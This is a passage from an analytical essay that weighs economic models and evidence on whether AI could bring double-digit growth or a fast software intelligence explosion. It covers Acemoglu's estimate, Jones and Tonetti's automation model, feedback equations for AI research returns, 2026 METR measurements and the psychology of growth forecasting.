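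The tests could also miss a sudden change, because they are designed to detect information capital gradually taking over the economy, which would leave traces in the statistics decades in advance. If growth rises sharply only once machines can do almost everything, the data might look ordinary until shortly before. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that no economic Singularity was under way by 2014, but weaker evidence about what more general AI could do later.

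### Nearly complete automation

Aghion and his co-authors ask what happens as machines take over more and more tasks. They begin with a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which σ is 1 and income per person grows at

g/(1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of production that machines carry out. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when α is a third, 2% when it is a half and 10% when it is 90%. Automation on its own thus makes growth accelerate, and there is no limit as α approaches 1.

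Machines have been replacing human labour for 200 years, yet during most of the twentieth century neither the growth rate nor capital's share of income rose much. Aghion, Jones and Jones explain this by combining automation with Baumol's cost disease. Capital's share of income rises when machines take over new tasks, but falls as the tasks they already do become cheaper. When these two effects balance, growth can stay steady even if machines do almost all tasks.

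If capital's share of income stays constant and people don't get better at the tasks they still do, output per person grows by x/(1 − σ) percent a year, where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces 2% growth. At that pace, raising the automated share of tasks from 90% to 99% would take about 230 years, and growth would stay at 2% throughout.

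A low elasticity does not by itself rule out double-digit growth. If machines took over half of the remaining human tasks within a decade, output per person would rise about 2.7-fold, or 10% a year, even at an elasticity of σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.5 it would rise fourfold, or 15% a year. Economists who expect slower growth must also believe that machines will take over work more slowly than this, or that the supply of machines won't keep up.

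The same reasoning applies to research. Aghion and his co-authors find that growth can explode if AI takes over producing both goods and ideas, but that a few research steps that still need people may prevent this. AI could also slow innovation if rivals used it to copy inventions quickly, since this would discourage the people whose research is still essential.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu's estimate, from his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, is among the lowest. It applies a standard rule that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size. Over ten years, the calculation is

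19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% ≈ 0.7%

Acemoglu started with the share of work that AI could affect. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, and that doing so would save 27% of the labour cost. Labour makes up about 57% of total costs. From these figures, he estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

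Two of these inputs are outdated because AI has improved. The 19.9% comes from ratings of what language models could do in 2023, long before AI agents were solving famous mathematical problems. The 27% is an average from experiments in which people used early AI assistants for writing and customer support, so it does not reflect systems that finish long tasks on their own.

The 23% figure is also dated, because it comes from a study of whether computer vision was worth its cost at the time. But slow adoption is still a reasonable assumption, since Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all in 2026.

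Small changes to each input have a large combined effect. Doubling the first three would raise the estimate eightfold, to about 0.56 points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula and got about 0.7 points, ten times Acemoglu's result.

The formula cannot produce double-digit growth, however capable AI becomes. If AI could do all work, every firm used it and labour cost nothing, the first three inputs would be 100% and the product would be 57%, or 4.6% a year over a decade. The formula is meant for modest cost savings, and it leaves out the additional investment and faster research that drive growth in the explosive models. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a useful forecast for tools like those of 2023, but not for machines that could replace workers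 in general.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas avoid this weakness because they accept an explosion in AI capabilities. They also accept that standard theory doesn't limit growth to single digits. A textbook model with a few harmless-looking numbers can produce explosive growth. But they list five assumptions that they think must all hold for this to happen in practice. They consider growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, and have backed this view with a bet.

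The first of the five is fast automation across the whole economy. It is also the most important, since the arithmetic above shows how strongly growth depends on how fast machines take over human tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business this pace has been fairly stable since 1950, at a little under 2% of the remaining tasks a year. Double-digit growth would require about four times that pace, sustained for years and extending to work such as nursing and construction.

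Consumers must also keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Moll and Imas list several things that could draw spending elsewhere, including messy jobs that are hard to automate, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value because another person provides them. In a separate essay, *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects people to spend more on relational services as machine-made goods become cheap. Workers would move into this "relational sector", much as 40% of the American workforce once moved from farms to factories and offices.

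Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that customers prefer a human provider for few current tasks. Today's share may be a poor guide to the future, because cost disease would make those tasks a much larger part of spending once everything else was cheap. Still, if people had to do only a tenth of tasks, output could rise enormously before that tenth held it back. The preference for human providers is therefore a better reason to expect growth to slow eventually than to expect it never to reach double digits.

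Another assumption is that people will buy the output and firms will invest to produce it. The writers Martin Ford and Jaron Lanier have argued that workers are also customers, so an economy that replaces them may lose the people who buy its products, a worry Imas discusses in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* This isn't inevitable, because whoever receives the income that workers lose can spend or invest it, and governments can redistribute it. But if the recipients save the money and firms see too few customers to justify new factories, output could fall well short of what machines can produce.

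So far, AI has added to demand. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that five large firms' annual investment is forecast to rise from $155 billion in 2022 to $755 billion in 2026. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported, or by about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. However, these figures don't test the worry about lost wages, because Carollo and colleagues found only small and mixed effects on jobs.

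Moll and Imas also assume that AI-driven cyberattacks will not destroy much economic value. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI, which arrive only after machines have taken over most tasks. But bottlenecks may bring the dangers forward, because damage to one essential system can harm everything that depends on it. For example, a hacker who disabled the financial system could harm other industries without attacking them directly.

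However, cyberattacks would have to get steadily worse to keep growth low. If they destroyed 5% of output every year, the economy would be 5% smaller than otherwise but could grow just as fast. They would do more lasting harm to growth if fear of attacks kept hospitals, banks and power companies from handing work to AI.

The remaining assumption is that AI automates research and development, so that technology improves explosively. One of several reasons to doubt this is that AI research may need more computing power as well as more researchers. But double-digit growth may not require faster research, since neither Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation for AI workers nor the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues relies on it.

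So Moll and Imas go too far in saying that all five assumptions must hold. Listing the assumptions separately can also make the outcome seem less likely than it is. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But AI good enough to automate most work quickly would probably also be good at research and at defending computers, which makes the assumptions more likely to hold together. Moll and Imas's argument is strongest on timing, because slow adoption could keep growth below 10% until the 2040s even if everything else went as AI insiders expect.

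### What happens when machines can do everything

The main reply to all these arguments is that bottlenecks disappear if machines can do every task. In Nordhaus's example, flying an aircraft with one pilot instead of two doubles output per pilot, but replacing the last pilot with a computer removes the limit altogether. Past machines made human work more productive, whereas sufficiently general AI would make it unnecessary. Nordhaus points out that although people might invent new kinds of work, as they have before, superintelligent machines could learn new tasks faster than people could create them.

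A task still done by humans limits growth only if the rest of the economy can't expand without it. People may always prefer to watch human athletes, for example, but a shortage of athletes would not stop machines from building more power stations and chip factories.

Full automation might not be necessary either. In the GATE model, growth can pass 20% long before that, and Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth passes 30% once AI does about 50–70% of useful tasks. These results depend on weaker bottlenecks than Jones and Tonetti assume. GATE's default σ is equivalent to about 0.6, while theirs is 0.3. By their formula, making half the economy infinitely productive would multiply output by 2.9 with GATE's value but by only 1.3 with theirs.

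In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) argues that we can infer little from economic theory alone about how even full automation would affect GDP growth, partly because the economy would also produce new goods. This is a reason for caution both in predicting double-digit growth and in ruling it out.

Jones and Tonetti's model is especially useful because it can produce either ordinary growth or an explosion. In the model, part of the economy's output pays for research. New ideas improve machines much faster than people, so machines take over more tasks, output rises and research spending rises with it. Bottlenecks slow this loop because tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of only 0.3.

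The calculations cover two scenarios. In one, AI continues the pattern of past automation in American business. In the other, the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where machines have improved and replaced human work unusually fast.

| | AI continues past automation | Whole economy resembles the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
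| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Strength of feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Annual growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |

In the computer-industry version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In the other version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated.

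The feedback measure Φ plays much the same role as r + d in Davidson's theory. If it is above 1, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti show that it is approximately

Φ ≈ [ψ + x/(1 − σ)]/g

where ψ is how fast people improve at the tasks they do, x is again the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth of output. With ψ = 0.5%, σ = 0.3 and g = 3%, Φ is about 1 when x is 1.7% and about 2 when x is 4%.

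The first version is so close to the threshold that a small change could push it across. With σ = 0.5 and the other figures unchanged, Φ would be about 1.3. Even with Φ at 0.95, growth would eventually approach 19% a year if the population kept growing by 1% a year. But growth would rise toward that rate extremely slowly, so how quickly machines improve and take over work matters much more for this century than whether growth eventually explodes.

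The share of tasks that machines can never do affects growth even later. Jones and Tonetti compared three cases: machines eventually do everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero, or people always have to do 3% of tasks, perhaps including comforting patients with dementia. In the long run, growth explodes in the first case and falls to 0.5% a year in the third. But if AI continues the past trend in automation, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

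The pace of past automation is the weakest part of the evidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each period. Its estimates of the automated share for private business were 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation actually happened half as fast, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti describe their paper as preliminary, and the numbers have varied between versions. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest case, instead of 9.6%.

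Critics mainly object that past automation may be a poor guide to AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) questions whether numbers fitted to earlier machines will still apply, much as Yudkowsky questioned estimates based on human researchers. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, with σ = 0.3 and a steady capital share, 30% growth would require machines to take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly four times the pace in the computer industry, the fastest-automating sector they measured.

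## Whether AI research can speed itself up enough for a fast takeoff

The dispute over a fast takeoff is about how much faster AI research goes when AI does more of it, and whether each gain leads to further gains. A takeoff could happen inside a few data centres before GDP or other national statistics showed anything unusual. Slow progress in nursing or construction weighs heavily in forecasts of economic growth but would do little to prevent a takeoff.

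### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, in an exchange later collected as *The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a single project might find a few deep insights, build an AI that could improve itself, and very quickly leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson's main objection was that a single project could pull so far ahead only with a leap that was large, useful for almost every kind of work, and secret enough that rivals couldn't copy it. He argued that such leaps are rare, that most progress consists of many small improvements that each help with a few tasks, and that ideas leak out through publications, products and staff who change jobs. Hanson also thought each great jump in growth had been shared more widely than the one before. Early humans displaced their closest relatives almost entirely,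 whereas other countries soon copied Britain's factories.

Hanson argues against a fast takeoff by a single project, but he expects a new growth mode in which the world economy doubles in months or less. Agreeing with him is therefore no reason to expect growth of 2% a year.

So far, the leaders in AI have not pulled far ahead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This fits Hanson's picture, but if the leader's research became ten times faster, a four-month lead would amount to more than three years of progress at today's pace. Hanson's argument about leaks therefore depends partly on how much AI research accelerates.

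### The feedback equation

Chan and his 21 co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that an intelligence explosion could come from software alone, with no growth in computing hardware. In their model, A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

As in the models of economic growth, λ measures how progress scales with effort and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

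dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

with c = k^λ. The growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is larger than β. In other words, the software explodes if r = λ/β exceeds 1, because each improvement then adds more research effort than the next improvement requires.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A raises that growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the time better software takes to halve the computing needed to train a model of given ability. After about 17 months, progress is ten times faster than today, and a year's progress at today's pace takes five weeks. If nothing intervened, A would reach infinity after 19 months.

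### Where the estimate of r comes from

A λ of 1.40 is strange because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Many economists hold that λ cannot exceed 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Chan and colleagues also list duplication as a friction. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r is 0.99 and there is no explosion.

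Chan and colleagues define λ as the returns to scale on research labour but don't defend a value above 1. They averaged the figures for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic in a note to that article. They explain that the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

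The equation gives some grounds for this hope. If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, r must equal the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Any λ and β with that ratio fit the record equally well. Capping λ at 1 therefore means lowering β too, to about 0.72. The model still produces an explosion, but progress takes about 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times faster. So if r is right, the implausible λ affects when the explosion happens more than whether it happens.

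But r is very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the 90% intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both extend below 1. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on a technique inspired by work in computer vision.

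They also estimated r using data from OpenAI. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, r comes to about 0.96. Ho and Whitfill think the true value may be higher, because OpenAI also drew on academic research, whose inputs probably grew more slowly. But Chan and colleagues note that all these estimates come from years when computing power grew very fast. Some software improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale, so with a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than these estimates.

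### Computing power for experiments

In the feedback equation, researchers are the only scarce input, but AI research also uses computing power for experiments. If a laboratory gained a million researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution σ between research labour and computing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, computing eventually limits research effort, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

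To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how much more computing per employee the companies used as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make computing a weak bottleneck. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, which become more expensive as models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

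So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. Better software can't relieve a shortage of large experiments, because it reduces the computing needed for them and for the largest models by the same proportion. The second estimate is particularly shaky. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which is the quantity whose effect they wanted to measure.

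Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which σ is 1 and computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort. Multiplying AI researchers then expands only the remaining third, so r must be divided by three, which brings all their estimates of r below 1.

A computing bottleneck could still allow a great deal of acceleration. According to Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one standard formula, in which σ is about 0.83, implies that unlimited superintelligent AI labour would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. At that limit, a year's worth of progress would take about 12 days. A lower σ would mean a much lower limit.

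### Fast progress without an explosion

The ratio r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, not how fast it is at the start. Chan and colleagues' 17-month figure assumes that software progress starts at roughly today's pace, but full automation would probably raise that pace at once. They estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI uses around 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, so this output would be the equivalent of 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies currently employ.

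The table shows how long a thousandfold improvement in software would take under the feedback equation, first starting from today's pace and then if automation immediately made research ten times faster.

| Assumptions | r | Starting at today's pace | Starting ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | 1.39 | 18 months | 8 weeks |
| λ = 1, β = 0.72 | 1.39 | 22 months | 10 weeks |
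| λ = 1, β = 1.01 | 0.99 | 46 months | 20 weeks |
| λ = 0.47, β = 1.01 (computing is two-thirds of effort) | 0.46 | 35 years | 3.5 years |

With an initial tenfold jump, software could improve a thousandfold in under five months even if r were slightly below 1. Without that jump, the process would take a year and a half at an r of 1.39. The size of the initial jump may therefore matter as much for a fast takeoff as whether r exceeds 1, which is the focus of much of the literature.

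The size of that jump is at least as uncertain as r. Moving from thousands of researchers to millions increases labour a thousandfold, but if computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort rises only tenfold. Chan and colleagues argue for a large effect because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. This is plausible, but losing nine-tenths of a team can slow progress more than a tenfold expansion speeds it up, especially when everyone shares the same chips.

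Nor is a thousandfold improvement in efficiency the same as far superhuman intelligence, since it could be only what Ord calls a labour explosion.

### The time each round takes

In the equation, an improvement also helps research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, someone has to build it into a new system first, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the time it takes to complete the feedback loop once the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

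If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If the generations instead take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time has no limit and there is no mathematical singularity, however much each generation improves on the last. The two conditions of Ord's theorem are that the generation times add up to a finite total and that the gains add up to an infinite one. A fixed gain per generation meets the second condition, so a mathematical singularity depends mostly on how quickly the generation times shrink.

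Ord thinks it very unlikely that the delay can shrink towards zero. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but such gains soon run out unless the model itself improves, which takes months. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. He therefore finds it plausible that research will first speed up as machines replace people, then continue at a fast but constant percentage rate once the delay reaches its minimum, and finally slow as the possible improvements run out.

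This is a strong objection to a mathematical singularity but a weak one to a fast takeoff. If every generation still took three months but was ten times better than the last, AI would improve 10,000-fold in a year. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, using Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β. Any fixed delay between better software and more research effort removes the singularity from their model. But with a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a system that had improved 100-fold would have improved 10,000-fold about six months later and 100-million-fold about six months after that.

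Li and colleagues also show how the timing depends on the size of individual discoveries, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. The model keeps the average initial pace the same and lets discoveries arrive at random. If each discovery improves software by 1%, the explosion comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each doubles software quality, that range widens to between 10 and 32 months, and the chance of an explosion within a year rises from almost nothing to 14%. These figures are mathematical illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that even a precise value of r would not give a precise date if progress came in large leaps.

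### More AI researchers or better ones

Another problem is that the usual equation treats AI researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under this equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform.

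An intelligence explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant, but people still have to do the remaining tasks, which limits research output. In Tadepalli's model, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise research output about sixfold, and on 90% of tasks more than 350-fold. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, and AI labour never becomes abundant enough to reach those limits.

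The model has a version of r for each kind of progress, and both must exceed 1. Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other source, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

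The 49% therefore reflects ignorance about a few inputs more than a probability anyone should bet on. Tadepalli keeps λ at or below 1, so the result doesn't depend on the odd value in Chan and colleagues' calculation. The model also doesn't assume, as they do, that AI does all the research, because the share of tasks left to people only has to shrink quickly. However, it leaves out the computing needed for experiments, and including that could make an explosion less likely.

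### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and thinks its defenders have offered little. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the rate at which machine intelligence grows as the effort applied to improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Thorstad replies that Bostrom gave few good reasons to expect recalcitrance to stay low.

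Thorstad expects the difficulty of further progress to rise partly because ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But rising difficulty doesn't by itself prevent an explosion. Over that period, research effort grew by about 7% a year and the number of transistors by about 35%, which implies an r of about 5. In Yudkowsky's example of engineers running on their own chips, progress could therefore have accelerated even as each doubling became harder. However, Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort includes spending on equipment, so r would be lower for labour alone.

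Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting. The choice of scale, such as Elo ratings in chess, may explain part of this. Even so, he has identified a weak point in the feedback equation, which assumes that research effort grows in proportion to software quality. If effort grew only as A^θ, an explosion would require θλ to exceed β, which means θ above 0.72 with Chan and colleagues' figures. If effort grew only with the logarithm of A, growth would eventually slow whatever the value of λ. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that proportionality is "potentially questionable" when AI systems become more capable instead of cheaper to run. But they suggest effort could also grow more than proportionally, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

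Thorstad's remaining arguments, about bottlenecks and physical limits, are good reasons to think that growth can't accelerate forever, and Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1. But a fast takeoff needs acceleration only over a limited range, and nobody knows how far today's software is from its limits. Thorstad argues persuasively against confidence in a Singularity, but he doesn't show that r is below 1 now. The studies of r published since his paper address part of the gap he identified, but their intervals are too wide to show which side is right.

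### What the measurements of 2026 show

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that AI models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. According to Chan and colleagues, time horizons doubled roughly every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continued, by mid-2028 AI systems could complete tasks that take an expert several months.

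This is strong evidence that AI can do more and more of the work in AI research. But the tasks are mostly software problems, and a longer time horizon doesn't show how much faster a whole research programme moves when people still choose the questions and wait for large experiments. Tadepalli uses the trend in time horizons to estimate the returns for capability, but he also has to assume how the lengths of research tasks are distributed. Time horizons can't be used to estimate the returns for efficiency, which his model suggests are more likely to be the limiting factor.

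METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the speed of research itself. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether AI caused most of the increase.

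That attribution matters because AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power to run each model. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration.

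Mowshowitz takes the METR report as a sign that AI research could become fully self-improving within a year, partly because METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But the lack of a visible bottleneck is weaker evidence than it seems, because bottlenecks usually start to limit output only after most of the other work has become fast and cheap. A twofold acceleration may be too early for them to show.

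By mid-August 2026, AI agents used by OpenAI's research staff ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to figures from Li and colleagues that OpenAI published. This ratio measures running time rather than useful output, so a day an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as a day that produces an important improvement. OpenAI also notes that its computing grew at the same time and that human guidance remains important.

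To estimate r, researchers would need to know how much effective research effort has grown and how much software progress resulted, excluding gains from extra computing. In the feedback equation, the percentage growth rate of software quality is proportional to E^λ A^(−β), where E is effective research effort and A is software quality. If that growth rate doubled, effort could have doubled with λ equal to 1, or quadrupled with λ equal to 1/2. The doubling would also give almost no information about β, because ideas get noticeably harder to find only after software has improved a great deal.

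The published figures can't be combined into a reliable estimate of λ, because the labour figure comes from OpenAI and the progress figure from Anthropic, and a day of an agent's running time may be worth far more or less than a day of a researcher's work. If 3.1 agent workdays were as good as 3.1 human ones, OpenAI's research labour would have grown about fourfold. Combined with METR's doubled pace of progress, that would give a λ of about 0.5, so r would exceed 1 only if β were below 0.5. According to Ord, even an accurate estimate of the returns today could not confirm or rule out an explosion, since the returns may change as AI improves.

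## Why these beliefs form without models and resist argument

Most people who expect a Singularity, like most who dismiss the idea, have never estimated the returns to research. Writers on both sides attribute the other side's errors to causes such as hype, self-interest or an inability to look beyond recent history, but few have tested these explanations. The firmest evidence on why people hold these beliefs comes from experiments on how people judge compound growth, and from two projects in which people who disagreed about AI argued for months while researchers recorded their forecasts.

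### How people judge compound growth

In experiments, people usually underestimate exponential growth, a tendency known as exponential growth bias. This is evidence against the simple explanation that steep curves carry the public away, which would lead people to overestimate such growth. The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, who first studied the bias in 1975, asked people to extend number series and graphs that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value.

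In *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) measured the bias in a representative sample of the US population, with incentives for accurate answers. About a third of the sample appeared to ignore compounding and treat compound interest as simple interest, which adds the same amount every year. Such a person expects $100 to grow to $400 after 30 years at 10% a year, when it grows to about $1,745. People with a stronger bias had accumulated fewer assets.

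The mistake is specific to compounding, not just a general habit of guessing low. Something that loses 10% of its value each year still has 35% left after ten years, but a person who subtracts a tenth of the original value every year expects nothing to remain. People also don't realize how bad they are at these calculations. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff found that participants overestimated their ability to answer such questions, even with a spreadsheet.

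These findings are evidence against the idea that people expect a Singularity because they are impressed by exponential curves. But they don't show that people's growth forecasts are too low, because the bias can work in either direction. Someone who starts with an annual growth rate of 4.5% will probably underestimate how much incomes will rise. But someone who imagines a tenfold rise in income over 15 years and works backwards without compounding will divide the 900% gain by 15 and get 60% a year, when the correct rate is 16.6%.

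Most of this research is also about money. For example, the experiments in SABE's *Why Accumulation Bias Matters for Financial Decision Making* tested 280 people on the cost of starting to save late for retirement. AI insiders, who look at charts of exponential trends every week, may be much better at the arithmetic than the average saver. If they are making a mistake, it is more likely to be assuming that a trend will continue.

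### Work, motives and mathematics

Moll and Imas offer three explanations for growth forecasts they consider unrealistic. Their main one is that people may extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. A programmer whose AI agents now finish a week's work in an afternoon might imagine every other job changing as fast. This explanation fits the uneven spread of AI, which has transformed software development while most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

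It is still a conjecture, and the survey evidence is mixed. In Bryson Gillette's poll, the people who knew most about current AI were about twice as likely as those who knew least to consider a fast takeoff very likely. But in GovAI's older survey, people with degrees in computer science or engineering expected high-level machine intelligence somewhat later than everyone else. That survey came before AI changed how programmers work, so it doesn't test the conjecture well. Better evidence would come from comparing people in the same occupation whose jobs AI has changed to different degrees.

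Another explanation is motivated reasoning, or reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true. Many people at AI companies own shares in them, and believing that one's work is about to transform the world is flattering. But some of the most prominent people who expect a fast takeoff dread it and want governments to prevent it. The philosopher Dan Williams also points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that belief in imminent superintelligence extends well beyond AI companies, and that those who take it seriously include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records.

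Someone who dreads the Singularity can still have a motive for believing in it, such as a career built on warning about it. But one can invent a motive for almost any position. An economist whose life's work is a model of steady growth also has reasons to keep believing in that model.

The best evidence of biased reasoning comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of risk would be. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events won't soon prove them wrong.

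This interpretation is reasonable, but the difference between short-range and long-range forecasts could also reflect a sincere expectation that AI progress will accelerate. Hyperbolic growth looks ordinary for a long time before it becomes very fast, so a person with that expectation should make moderate forecasts for the near future and extreme ones for later. The overestimates of other people's forecasts are harder to explain this way.

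The last of the three explanations, that people are seduced by the elegant mathematics of growth theory, can apply only to the minority who have studied the models. Paul Romer has made a similar complaint about his fellow economists. In *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, Romer (2015) uses "mathiness" for a style that mixes words and symbols but leaves the links between theory and evidence loose. He was criticizing economists who had disagreed for more than two decades about how much power over prices to give firms in growth models, a dispute that had nothing to do with AI.

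Models of explosive growth are open to the same criticism, because a small change in an uncertain exponent can change the result from steady growth to infinite output. Yet the people who build these models are often less confident than people who have never used one. Erdil, for instance, expects explosive growth to arrive later than it does in his own GATE model.

### Religion, fiction and online communities

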